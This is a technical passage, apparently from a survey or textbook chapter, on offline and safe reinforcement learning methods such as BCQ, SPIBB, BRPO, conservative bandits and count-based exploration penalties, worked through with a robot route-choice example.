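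These guarantees require a deterministic environment. When outcomes are random, the frequencies in the data may match the true probabilities only after infinitely many samples. Another theorem in the paper covers random outcomes and shows convergence to the optimal policy, but it assumes that the learner keeps sampling every possible transition, in which case the constraint excludes no actions.

At the junction, the tabular rule admits only A and B, because C doesn't appear in the record, and it picks B for its higher average reward of 1.5. But outcomes at the junction are random, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that B is a good choice. If the record had contained one lucky trip down C with a reward of 3.0, the rule would have admitted C and picked it, because it gives an average from one trip the same weight as an average from a thousand.

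### BCQ: the best of ten plausible actions

Robots usually choose continuous quantities such as joint torques, and the same pair of state and action almost never occurs twice. The deep version of the method, BCQ, therefore asks whether an action is likely given the data. To act in state s, it takes three steps:

1. A generative model proposes n = 10 actions. The model is a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress recorded actions and reconstruct them, so that it can also produce similar new ones.
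2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ, in the direction that the critic rates higher.
3. The agent takes the adjusted action with the highest estimated value.

With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ just imitates the data. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning and becomes prone to the same extrapolation error.

BCQ also trains two critics and combines their estimates in a shared target:

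y = r + γ max over the candidates of [ 0.75 × lower estimate + 0.25 × higher estimate ]

If the critics' estimates of an action's value are 1.0 and 3.0, the target uses 1.5, whereas it uses 2.0 if both estimates are 2.0. The estimates tend to differ more where data are sparse, so this pessimism steers the policy away from actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on simulated walking and running robots. With the same settings throughout, it was the only method that matched or outperformed the behaviour policy in every task. Plain imitation did better only when all the data came from an expert. In a harder test, the batch held 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ performed much better than this noisy expert.

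BCQ's results depend on a tight enough constraint. On expert data, loosening it by raising Φ lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable. With slightly different settings, BCQ sometimes became unstable on a simulated cheetah after 750,000 or more updates. The researchers also tried replacing the generative model with a measure of uncertainty. They trained four or ten critics and a policy that minimised the critics' disagreement. This stabilised the value estimates, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions, so agreement among critics did not reliably show that an action resembled those in the data.

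Picking the best of ten proposals can also make rare actions much more common. A generative model that copied the junction record exactly would propose B with probability 4/104. B would then be among the ten proposals about 32% of the time, and the critic would choose it whenever it appeared. If the model instead proposed C with probability 0.01, its probability under the current policy, C would be among the ten proposals about 9.6% of the time. It would be chosen each time because the critic's estimate of 3.0 would be the highest. The failure rate would rise from 0.5% to 4.8%, just below the owner's limit.

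### A probability threshold for discrete actions

When there are only a few actions to choose from, the model can calculate each one's probability directly. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used this to simplify BCQ. If G(a|s) is the estimated probability that the behaviour policy takes action a, discrete BCQ picks the action with the highest value among those that satisfy

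G(a|s) / (highest G in state s) > τ

A threshold τ of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning and a threshold of 1 gives imitation. They used 0.3.

At the junction, B's estimated probability is only 0.04 times A's, so the discrete rule admits only A. The robot keeps to the route with the most evidence of safety and gives up B's higher reward. But the rule tests how common an action is relative to the most common one, and this ratio can be low even when there is plenty of evidence that the action is safe. If the record contained 100,000 trips on A and 4,000 on B, all without failure, B's relative probability would still be 0.04 and the rule would exclude it.

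Fujimoto and colleagues tested discrete BCQ on nine Atari video games. A partially trained DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm for discrete actions, collected the data: 10 million transitions per game, with 20% random actions in four-fifths of the episodes and almost none in the rest. BCQ outperformed every other offline method in all nine games. The standard off-policy algorithms generally did worse than the noisy policy that had produced the data.

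On most games, though, BCQ only matched the same DQN without its random actions. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that BCQ was closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning. They also discuss an apparently contrary result by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, who found that standard algorithms learned well from 50 million recorded transitions. Those data covered a DQN's entire training history, so they contained many different policies, and this broad coverage reduced the need for a constraint, as it did with the pendulum.

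### Staying in the support or close to the distribution

BCQ limits which actions are available, but in principle the critic can choose any of them every time. BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), another 2019 method, has a similar aim. As Fujimoto and colleagues describe it, BEAR trains a separate policy to maximise value while keeping the policy's *maximum mean discrepancy* from a generative model of the data below a limit. Maximum mean discrepancy measures how different two sets of samples are. Because it still compares distributions, BEAR only approximates a pure support constraint.

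Other methods keep the policy close to the behaviour policy's actual probabilities. BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor-critic) penalises divergence from the behaviour policy. TD3+BC adds imitation to a standard off-policy algorithm. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, give its update as

maximise the average of Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²

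where a is the recorded action.

The difference between a support constraint and a divergence limit matters most when a good action is rare in the data. A support constraint that allows B lets the junction robot take B on every trip. A limit of 0.1 on the KL divergence from the recorded frequencies would hold B to about 15% of trips. Ayabe and colleagues see the same problem in robots with faulty actuators. To compensate for the fault, a robot may need actions that are rare in its data, and a divergence limit discourages it from shifting towards them. If the data come from a consistent expert, both constraints amount to imitation, so the difference is small.

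A tight distribution constraint can be safer than a support constraint. If the data contain a harmful action once in a hundred steps, a support constraint may let the policy take it every time, whereas a tight distribution constraint keeps it rare. However, a penalty on distance to the recorded actions can also push a policy outside the support. Suppose the recorded drivers avoided an obstacle by steering left (−1) or right (+1) equally often. The average squared distance to their actions is 2 for either choice but only 1 for steering straight ahead (0). A policy that can output only one action per state would therefore minimise the penalty by driving into the obstacle.

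### When the learner goes back online

After offline training, designers often let the agent keep learning by acting, a stage known as *fine-tuning*. The constraint then hinders learning, because the agent can now test the actions the constraint ruled out. But removing the constraint exposes the agent to every error that remains in its critic.

In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) trained policies offline for three simulated robots and then switched to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm with no constraint. In two of the three tasks, performance fell to nearly random levels before it recovered. Three offline algorithms that kept their conservative updates largely avoided the drop but learned slowly. A temporary drop may be acceptable in a simulator, but Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital's heating system, where it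 would affect patients.

They explain the collapse with a small example. An agent has learned the best action in a familiar state, but its critic overrates another state that the data never covered. One exploratory action takes the agent there. The next update raises the value of that action in the familiar state, and the agent abandons the action that worked. It needs further bad trials to recover, and sometimes it never does. In *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned policies with critics whose rankings of actions did not match the policy's. Performance fell sharply at the start and stayed low, whereas critics adjusted to match the policy gave stable results.

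Cal-QL (2023) was an influential earlier attempt to smooth the transition. It builds on conservative Q-learning, which lowers value estimates for actions outside the data. Cal-QL calibrates these estimates against a reference value so that they don't have to be relearned online. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) found in *ANCHOR* that tuning Cal-QL could reduce the early collapse on two maze tasks, but not consistently across tasks. Their test was demanding because they discarded the offline data before fine-tuning, whereas Cal-QL normally keeps training on it.

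Storage limits or privacy rules may force designers to delete the old data, so whether those data are needed has become a central question. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) proposed WSRL, in which the pretrained policy collects some new transitions before it starts to learn from them. WSRL learned at least as fast as methods that kept the old data. Cho and colleagues later varied the length of this warm-up and found that the warm-up did not reliably prevent collapse.

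ANCHOR adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the pretrained policy. The penalty's weight β starts high and falls linearly to zero. In tests on six robot tasks with 400,000 online steps each, performance collapsed early without the penalty. With a constant penalty, performance stayed stable but often improved less, especially if the pretrained policy was weak. The declining penalty gave the best average final success rate and substantially reduced the early drop. It did not help in the hardest maze, where the agent never improved on its pretrained policy.

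In a single state, the ideal policy under this penalty is proportional to π_off(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β), where π_off is the pretrained policy. With the junction's initial probabilities and the critic's estimates, this policy chooses C 2.6% of the time at β = 2, 6.8% at β = 1 and 34% at β = 0.5. The failure rate rises from 1.3% to 17% as β falls from 2 to 0.5. The schedule depends only on the number of steps, so it would relax the penalty at the same pace even if the critic had not yet corrected its estimate for C.

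Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, reach a different answer with a design similar to BCQ's. In the most similar version, a generative model proposes actions and a critic picks the best. Many methods keep training the model on the agent's own actions after the old data are gone. Islam and colleagues found that this makes the model lose the original range of actions. The agent then collects narrower data, and training on it makes the critic worse too. Freezing the model while continuing to train the critic prevented this. The table gives success rates on two tasks after 1 million online steps.

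| When training of the action model stopped | Two-cube task | Ant soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| After 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| After 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| After 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The paper used only three random seeds per task, and the size of the gap depends on the setup. In another experiment, every configuration that kept training the model ended with a success rate of zero. Collecting 25,000 transitions before fine-tuning prevented the worst failures, but freezing the model still gave better results.

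Using a permanently frozen model appears to conflict with Cho and colleagues' finding that a permanent constraint limits improvement, but the difference is probably due to the type of constraint. Their KL penalty discourages any large shift in probabilities, whereas a frozen model only limits which actions the critic can choose from. This explanation is untested, because Cho and colleagues and Islam and colleagues used different tasks and did not compare their methods directly. The frozen model also has to represent several distinct actions in the same state. When Islam and colleagues replaced it with a simple bell-shaped distribution, performance collapsed.

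### Good reward from unsafe data

BCQ's updates include no separate term for safety. The critic estimates reward, and the generative model learns which actions are common in the data, whether or not they are safe. A crash affects the learned policy only if it lowers the recorded reward.

Suppose the junction data came from a robot that took C on nine trips in ten, with an average reward of 3.0, and A on the rest, with an average reward of 1.0. The robot's failure rate was 45%. The tabular rule allows both routes and picks C. The discrete rule excludes A, the only safe route, because A's relative probability is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is below the threshold of 0.3. It therefore picks C too. Under either rule the failure rate rises to 50%, even if the critic makes no errors.

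Online fine-tuning corrects mistakes about reward, so it doesn't solve this problem. If C's average reward really is 3.0, more trials will confirm that C is the most rewarding route. The fine-tuning studies by Wang, Cho and Islam and their colleagues measured rewards or success rates. A robot can complete its task on every attempt and still hit someone on the way, so a stable curve in those results is not evidence that the agent stayed within a cost limit.

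## Baseline bootstrapping: changing only what the data can justify

The tabular form of batch-constrained Q-learning would send the junction robot down route C after one lucky recorded trip, because it ignores how many trips lie behind an average. *Safe policy improvement* makes that number decisive. The learner receives a batch and the baseline policy that produced it. In the definition that Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) give in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, its new policy π must satisfy

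J_r(π) ≥ J_r(baseline) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − p

Here ζ is the loss of reward the owner will tolerate, and p is the accepted risk of a larger loss. "Safe" therefore means that reward is unlikely to fall by more than ζ, so harm counts only if the reward reflects it.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a method called SPIBB. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the batch. If a pair has fewer than N visits, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. SPIBB gives the remaining probability in that state to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. It then re-estimates the values under the new policy and reassigns the probabilities, repeating until the policy stops changing.

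In one of the paper's examples, a state has four actions with estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the baseline takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The first and fourth actions have too few visits to support their estimates, so their probabilities stay at 0.1 and 0.2, even though the fourth has the highest estimate. Of the other two, the third has the higher estimate, so it takes the second's share and rises to 0.7.

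A variant of SPIBB lets poorly sampled actions lose probability but never gain any. In the example, it cuts the first action to 0 and raises the third to 0.8. The variant has no safety proof, yet it was safer than SPIBB in most experiments. Laroche and colleagues link this to the baseline's tendency to choose better-than-average actions. When the data came from random actions instead, the variant lost its advantage.

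### How many visits are enough

If every state-action pair has at least N visits, where

N = [ 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ] × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / p )

then simply optimising on a model estimated from the batch already meets the guarantee. V is the largest total reward a policy can collect, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Since p appears only inside the logarithm, extra confidence is cheap. Precision is expensive, because halving ζ quadruples N.

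The paper's first test problem has 25 states, 4 actions, a maximum total reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. For a tolerated loss of 0.1, the formula requires about 8.2 million visits to every state-action pair at 95% confidence and 8.7 million at 99%.

SPIBB's own theorem removes the requirement that every pair reach the count. Pairs below the threshold keep their baseline probabilities, and the possible loss becomes

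ζ = [ 4V / (1 − γ) ] × √( (2/N) ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / p ) ) − (gain predicted by the estimated model)

The designer can choose N freely, but a small N gives a weak guarantee. On the same problem, with N = 10 and 95% confidence, the first term is about 181, although no policy can lose more than 1. The theorem explains why a higher threshold is safer, but its bound is too loose to guarantee safety at the thresholds people use.

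Engelen and colleagues point out that researchers usually set N by hand because the theoretical sample sizes are too large. They cite a newer bound in which the required count grows logarithmically with the number of states instead of linearly, as in the original formula. Their own method also pools data. If one unknown slip probability governs every move on an icy floor, every recorded move helps estimate it. Pooling requires the designer to know in advance which probabilities are equal. In their tests, combining it with techniques for discarding actions that cannot be optimal made learning several orders of magnitude more data-efficient. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the data needed for a full guarantee as substantial.

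### SPIBB's experiments

The first test problem is a 5 × 5 grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner, but each move goes in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best possible policy scores 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 batches for each setting, trained a policy on each, and reported the average score and the average over the worst 1% of runs.

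Ordinary offline learning improved on the baseline on average, but its worst policies were catastrophic, sometimes even with very large batches. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large batch might contain only one or two examples of them, and a lucky outcome misled the learner. With SPIBB, even the worst 1% of runs generally matched or beat the baseline, except when a low threshold was combined with batches of only ten trajectories. A competing method that penalised rarely recorded actions did about as well on average, but some of its runs on small batches fell below the baseline.

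The benefit of SPIBB depends on how good the baseline is. On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, ordinary offline learning was better on average and safer, because almost any change was an improvement, while SPIBB was too cautious until the batches grew. With a baseline close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods avoided performing worse than the baseline.

Exact counts are useless for a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds. Laroche and colleagues instead used a pseudo-count that adds up the similarity between the current state and recorded states in which the baseline took the same action. They combined SPIBB with DQN and ran each setting 300 times. Without the constraint, DQN did significantly worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. A threshold of 1 beat the baseline on average, but the worst 10% of runs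 beat it only at thresholds of 8 or more. The similarity measure was a simple distance that suited this task, and a poor measure could give an untested action a high pseudo-count.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) softens the all-or-nothing threshold. It reports better average performance and better safety than SPIBB with a threshold of 10.

### The junction with a count threshold

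The junction record contains 100 trips on A, 4 on B and none on C. With a threshold of 10, B and C both have too little data, so they keep their baseline probabilities. That leaves only A to optimise, so the policy doesn't change. With a threshold of 3, only C keeps its baseline probability of 0.01, and the remaining 0.99 can be divided between A and B. B has the higher average reward, so the new policy takes B with probability 0.99.

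| Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10 visits | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 3 visits | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In both cases, the critic's estimate of 3.0 for C has no effect. But with a threshold of 3, the policy depends almost entirely on B's four trips. To be 95% confident that B fails on fewer than 5% of trips, the owner would need 59 trips without a failure, or 90 for 99% confidence.

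SPIBB also never removes C, so the resulting policy is only as safe as the baseline. If the baseline takes C on nine trips in ten and the batch contains five trips, SPIBB with a threshold of 10 returns that same unsafe policy. As with BCQ, more data would not help if C really yields more reward.

### BRPO: a different allowance for each action

A count threshold treats an action with 9 visits and one with 11 completely differently. A uniform limit on divergence has the opposite fault, since it allows the same change in a state with thousands of recorded visits as in one with three. Sohn, Chow and colleagues (2020), in *BRPO*, learned how much change to allow for each state and action. Their policy is a mixture:

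π(a|s) = [1 − w(s, a)] × baseline(a|s) + w(s, a) × candidate(a|s)

The weight w ranges from 0, where the policy follows the baseline, to 1, where it follows a learned candidate policy. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration used the same mixing weight in every state. BRPO (batch residual policy optimization) learns the weights and the candidate together by maximising a lower bound on the improvement over the baseline. The bound rises as the policy moves towards actions with a high advantage, but it includes a penalty that grows with the size of the change. All its terms are averages under the baseline, so the learner can estimate them from the batch.

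Sohn and colleagues tested BRPO on balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft, three standard control tasks. They trained a baseline to 75% of optimal performance, then recorded 100,000 transitions at each of five levels of added randomness. BRPO earned a higher average reward than the data-collecting policy in all 15 combinations of task and randomness level, and beat a version with a single tuned weight in 13. SPIBB did worse than the data-collecting policy in four. On the least random pole-balancing data, the data-collecting policy scored 219, SPIBB 29, the single-weight version 221 and BRPO 336.

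These results support varying the allowance, but they are weaker evidence of safety than the SPIBB experiments. Sohn and colleagues used five random seeds and reported averages and spreads, with no separate score for the worst runs. They also reported each method with its best settings for each task, which an owner who can't test policies would not know. The theoretical bound assumes the advantages are correct, and its practical version replaces a worst case over starting states with an average. They left an analysis of limited data for later work. At the junction, the four trips on B could still give a misleading advantage, and the bound would not correct for it.

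Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, extended safe policy improvement to agents that keep collecting data. They use the agent's current policy as the baseline for each update and keep the new policy close to it. They also train the agent to predict transitions and rewards, and their analysis links the prediction errors to the quality of the agent's state representation. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded the performance of proximal policy optimization.

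### Exploring on a budget

An agent that can act does not have to wait for a batch to justify a change. It can follow the baseline most of the time and use the reward it earns there to pay for experiments. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked this out for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions and its choices do not affect later situations. Their example is a company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. If the default action earns μ₀ per round on average, the constraint is

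total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t, for every t

with α = 0.1 for the company. The budget is the difference between the two sides.

Suppose A is the default route at the junction and earns 1.0 per trip, α is 0.1, and no route can earn less than 0 on average. Each trip on A adds 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 to the budget. A trip on an untested route might earn nothing, while the requirement still rises by 0.9. The robot must therefore take A nine times before it can try an untested route once. With α = 0.05, it needs 19 trips on A.

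Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the action with the highest plausible value. The range of plausible values for an action narrows as the agent tries it more often. The algorithm then checks whether the budget would stay at or above zero if every action other than the default were worth only its lowest plausible value. If so, it tries the action it picked, and otherwise it takes the default. It also revalues past trials as it learns. If the robot has taken B 20 times and B's lowest plausible value rises from 0 to 1.0, the budget grows by 20, enough for 22 trips on another untested route.

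The simplest alternative is to follow the default until the budget covers everything the learner could lose later. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case *regret* (the reward lost compared with always taking the best action), whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term proportional to 1/(αμ₀). They also prove that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of this kind.

The main version of the constraint applies to expected reward, so a run of bad luck can still push the agent's actual reward below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to actual reward instead.

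Neither version protects the robot from C. Once nine trips on A have filled the budget, the robot may use it to try C, and a wreck reduces the budget only if it lowers the reward. If C's true average reward is 3.0, trips on C even refill the budget.

### When an experiment changes the state

In a Markov decision process, an experiment can also leave the agent in a worse state. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that an action can look safe for one step and still lead to states from which the agent can't meet the constraint. Returning to the baseline may not restore the budget immediately, because the baseline now starts from a different state.

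CUCRL2 compares the expected reward of the whole sequence of policies with what the baseline would have earned from the original starting state. It first computes a policy that would be best under optimistic assumptions, then pessimistically estimates the total reward from this policy and those it has already run. If that total stays above the limit, CUCRL2 runs the new policy for a stretch of steps. Otherwise, it runs the baseline. Either way, it uses the new data to improve its model.

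Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint holds at every step. Regret grows with the square root of time, as it does for UCRL2, the unconstrained algorithm they built on. The number of steps that use the baseline can grow at the same rate, though it need not in bandits.

The experiment used a small inventory problem with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per step, against an optimum of 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 met the constraint throughout the first 15,000 steps, the early period examined. UCRL2 violated it a significant part of the time, especially when α was small. CUCRL2 learned more slowly at first because it had to build up a budget.

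The proof assumes that, under every policy, the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time. A warehouse can meet this assumption because it can restock after bad decisions, but a robot that can be wrecked doesn't meet it. The main guarantee therefore doesn't cover irreversible harm, which is often the main reason for exploring cautiously. A version of the guarantee for fixed-length episodes starts each episode from the same state, so it requires a working robot every time.

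A cumulative budget also allows many bad episodes in a row. After 90 trips on A with α = 0.1, the robot's total reward is 9 above the required minimum, enough for ten consecutive trips with no reward. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) instead requires the expected reward of every episode to stay close to the baseline's, so earlier good episodes can't offset a disastrous one.

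*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes conservative exploration, which restricts the learning process, from constrained Markov decision processes, which restrict the optimal policy, possibly through signals unrelated to reward. An owner who cares about wrecks during training needs both a separate cost signal and a constraint on learning.

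### Recommending items that the logs don't contain

Recommender systems keep facing actions with no data as new songs and films arrive. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) studies how to recommend such items without losing too much reward. Its first method, Safe OPG (safe off-policy policy gradient), aims to keep the new policy's expected reward above a threshold with high probability. In the experiments, the threshold was 95% of the logging policy's reward.

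Safe OPG trains on half of the logs and uses the other half to compute a lower bound on the new policy's reward. The method strengthens a term that imitates rewarding actions in the logs if the bound is below a threshold, and relaxes that term if the bound is above it. The bound is strictly valid only if the policy is independent of the second half, which is only approximately true because each check influences the next update.

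To compute the bound, Safe OPG reweights each logged reward by how much more or less often the new policy would choose that item, up to a cap. A new item has no logged rewards, so it contributes nothing. If a policy shifts 10% of its recommendations evenly from logged items to new ones, the estimated reward falls by about 10%, even if users would love the new items. The imitation term can't favour new items either.

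Kiyohara and colleagues observed this caution in a simulation based on film ratings, with 800 films in the logs and 200 new ones. Safe OPG never broke the limit, but it hardly ever recommended a new film, even when the logging policy was far worse than random choice. Methods without the safety check recommended many more new films but often broke the limit.

Their second method, DEPSUE, spreads learning over several deployments. Each new policy must keep the average reward across all deployments above the threshold, so surplus reward from earlier deployments allows more exploration later. Suppose the logging policy earns 1.0 and the threshold is 0.95. If the first deployment earns 1.05, the second needs a lower bound of only 2 × 0.95 − 1.05 = 0.85. After four deployments at 1.05, the fifth needs just 0.55, so DEPSUE, like the bandit budget, permits a poor policy after several good ones.

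Kiyohara and colleagues also tested DEPSUE on a document-labelling dataset converted into a recommendation task with simulated rewards. The table compares one deployment, which is the same as Safe OPG, with five deployments and a rule that picks a new item at random 5% of the time. Rewards are relative to the logging policy.

| Logging policy | Method | Runs that broke the limit | Reward | Share of new items |
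|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Safe OPG | 0 of 30 | 1.094 | 9.1% |
| Poor | DEPSUE, five deployments | 0 of 30 | 1.032 | 10.8% |
| Poor | 5% rule | 0 of 30 | 0.992 | 5.0% |
| Medium | Safe OPG | 0 of 30 | 1.099 | 3.2% |
| Medium | DEPSUE, five deployments | 0 of 30 | 1.010 | 6.7% |
| Medium | 5% rule | 0 of 30 | 0.984 | 5.0% |
| Near-optimal | Safe OPG | 0 of 30 | 1.038 | 1.1% |
| Near-optimal | DEPSUE, five deployments | 2 of 30 | 0.968 | 2.4% |
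| Near-optimal | 5% rule | 0 of 30 | 0.978 | 5.0% |

Two methods without a safety check broke the limit in all 30 runs with every logging policy. Repeated deployments increased the share of new items in each case, most with the medium logging policy. When the logging policy was near-optimal, little surplus was available for new items. DEPSUE then broke the limit in two runs, within its permitted error rate. The 5% rule recommended twice as many new items, earned slightly more and never broke the limit.

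## Count-based exploration and its reversal into a penalty

SPIBB uses visit counts to decide where a policy may change. Earlier methods used counts to set an exploration bonus, which shrinks as the agent tries an action more often. Subtracting this bonus instead of adding it discourages actions that are rare in the data.

### Optimism and the bonus β/√N

Many exploration methods follow the principle of *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which Amin and colleagues describe as preferring actions whose values are uncertain. Conservative UCB follows this principle when it experiments, taking the action whose confidence interval (its range of plausible values) has the highest upper bound. The agent earns a good reward if the choice turns out well; otherwise, the interval narrows and the agent moves on.

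Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a simple form of optimism works in problems with many states. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), estimates average rewards R̂ and transition probabilities T̂ from experience and then solves

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β/√N(s, a)

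N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and the last term is the bonus, scaled by the constant β. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the bonus tracks the width of a confidence interval.

Because the bonus is part of the equation for long-run value, it also raises the value of familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar places, so the agent can plan a long path to an action it has not tried. Kakade and Langford's corridor, where a random policy needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, has only 50 states and 150 state-action pairs. If moves always succeed, an optimistic agent can reach any state in at most 49 steps, so it can try all 150 pairs within about 7,500 steps.

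Strehl and Littman's proof calls a state-action pair "known" once the agent has tried it m times, with m large enough for accurate estimates. If the agent is unlikely to meet an unknown pair soon, its estimates are good where it needs them, and its policy is close to optimal. If it is likely to meet one, it is about to learn something, and this can happen only a limited number of times before every pair is known. With high probability, the agent's policy is therefore within ε of optimal on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that number is

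|S|²|A| / ( ε³ (1 − γ)⁶ )

For a problem the size of the SPIBB grid, with 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, this comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ steps at ε = 0.1. The best lower bound Strehl and Littman knew of is only 20,000 steps, so the true number may be far smaller.

### What the guarantee permits

This guarantee does not protect against harm. Strehl and Littman do not limit when the agent can act poorly, because it may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the environment, and any learner will make mistakes there. The guarantee also compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. If a robot destroys itself on its first trip and can never receive any reward again, all policies are equally good from then on, so none of its later steps count as mistakes and it would satisfy the bound.

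The proof also requires a large β. For the same grid, with m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula gives β ≈ 59. The bonus then exceeds the largest possible single-step reward until the agent has tried an action about 3,500 times.

At the junction, a large β can lead to many wrecked robots. Let the bonus be β/√(N + 1), which stays finite for an untried route. Suppose C gives a reward of 1 when the robot arrives and 0 when it crashes, for a true average of 0.5, and the critic replaces its guess of 3.0 with the observed average after the first trip. The robot tries C first because C has both the highest estimate and the largest bonus. With β = 1, the robot takes C at most three times before settling on B, but with β = 10, it takes C about 55 times in the first 1,000 trips, which wrecks about 27 robots.

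### Pseudo-counts

SPIBB's helicopter test used pseudo-counts because exact counts are useless in large problems. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) introduced pseudo-counts for exploration in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. They derived the pseudo-counts from a density model, which assigns a probability to each state and learns from every state the agent visits.

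Let ρ be the probability of a state before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model were simply counting, the first would be N/n and the second (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of observations. Solving these two equations for N gives

pseudo-count = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more observation of a state raises the density model's probability for it from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.9. If the probability rises only to 0.021, the model has less to learn from the state, and the pseudo-count is 19.6. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the method depends on assumptions about the density model. For example, the model must never lower the probability of a state it has just seen, and its learning rate must fall over time.

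Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts on *Freeway*, a video game in which a chicken crosses a road. The agent alternated between waiting and crossing every 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones. But it also rose slightly during a period of waiting, because the screens for waiting and crossing look partly alike. This error does little harm to exploration, but it is more worrying in a method that treats a high count as a sign of safety, because a dangerous state that looks like a familiar one could get a high count before the agent has ever met it.

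Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus of 0.05/√(pseudo-count + 0.01) to the reward. This is 0.5 for a completely new state, 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. The square root matters because, according to a proof by Kolter and Ng that they cite, a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of visits, fades too early to guarantee near-optimal learning.

Their best-known result came from *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very sparse rewards in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. In a wider test on 60 games with A3C, another standard algorithm, the agent did little better than random play in 10 games with the bonus, compared with 15 without it. *Montezuma's Revenge* is full of traps, but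 the agent's deaths caused no real harm, and the experiment measured only progress and points.

### Subtracting the bonus

For learners with a fixed batch, which cannot test their overestimates, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed subtracting the bonus. The obvious way is to lower each recorded reward by the bonus b, which gives the critic the target

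r − b(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

This does almost nothing. The pair (s, a) comes from the batch, so its penalty is small, while the maximum still runs over next actions that the batch may never contain. The penalty has to act on those next actions:

r + γ max [ Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′) ]

The robot took the step that leads to the junction on all 104 recorded trips, and the step itself earns no reward. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 3/√(N + 1), penalising the recorded reward subtracts only 0.29 and still uses C's erroneous value of 3.0, so the target is 2.68. Penalising the next actions instead leaves A with 0.70, B with 0.16 and C with 0, so the target is 0.69. If A's true value is 1.0, the correct target when the robot takes A next is 0.99. The second target is therefore somewhat too low, but C's error no longer affects the value of the earlier state.

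Rezaeifar and colleagues show that the two versions would lead to the same policies if the learner could update every state-action pair exactly. In that case, a penalty on C's reward would lower C's value before any other estimate used that value. But the batch contains no trip on C, so that update never happens. The policy must also subtract the penalty when it chooses actions, or the robot would still take C when it reached the junction.

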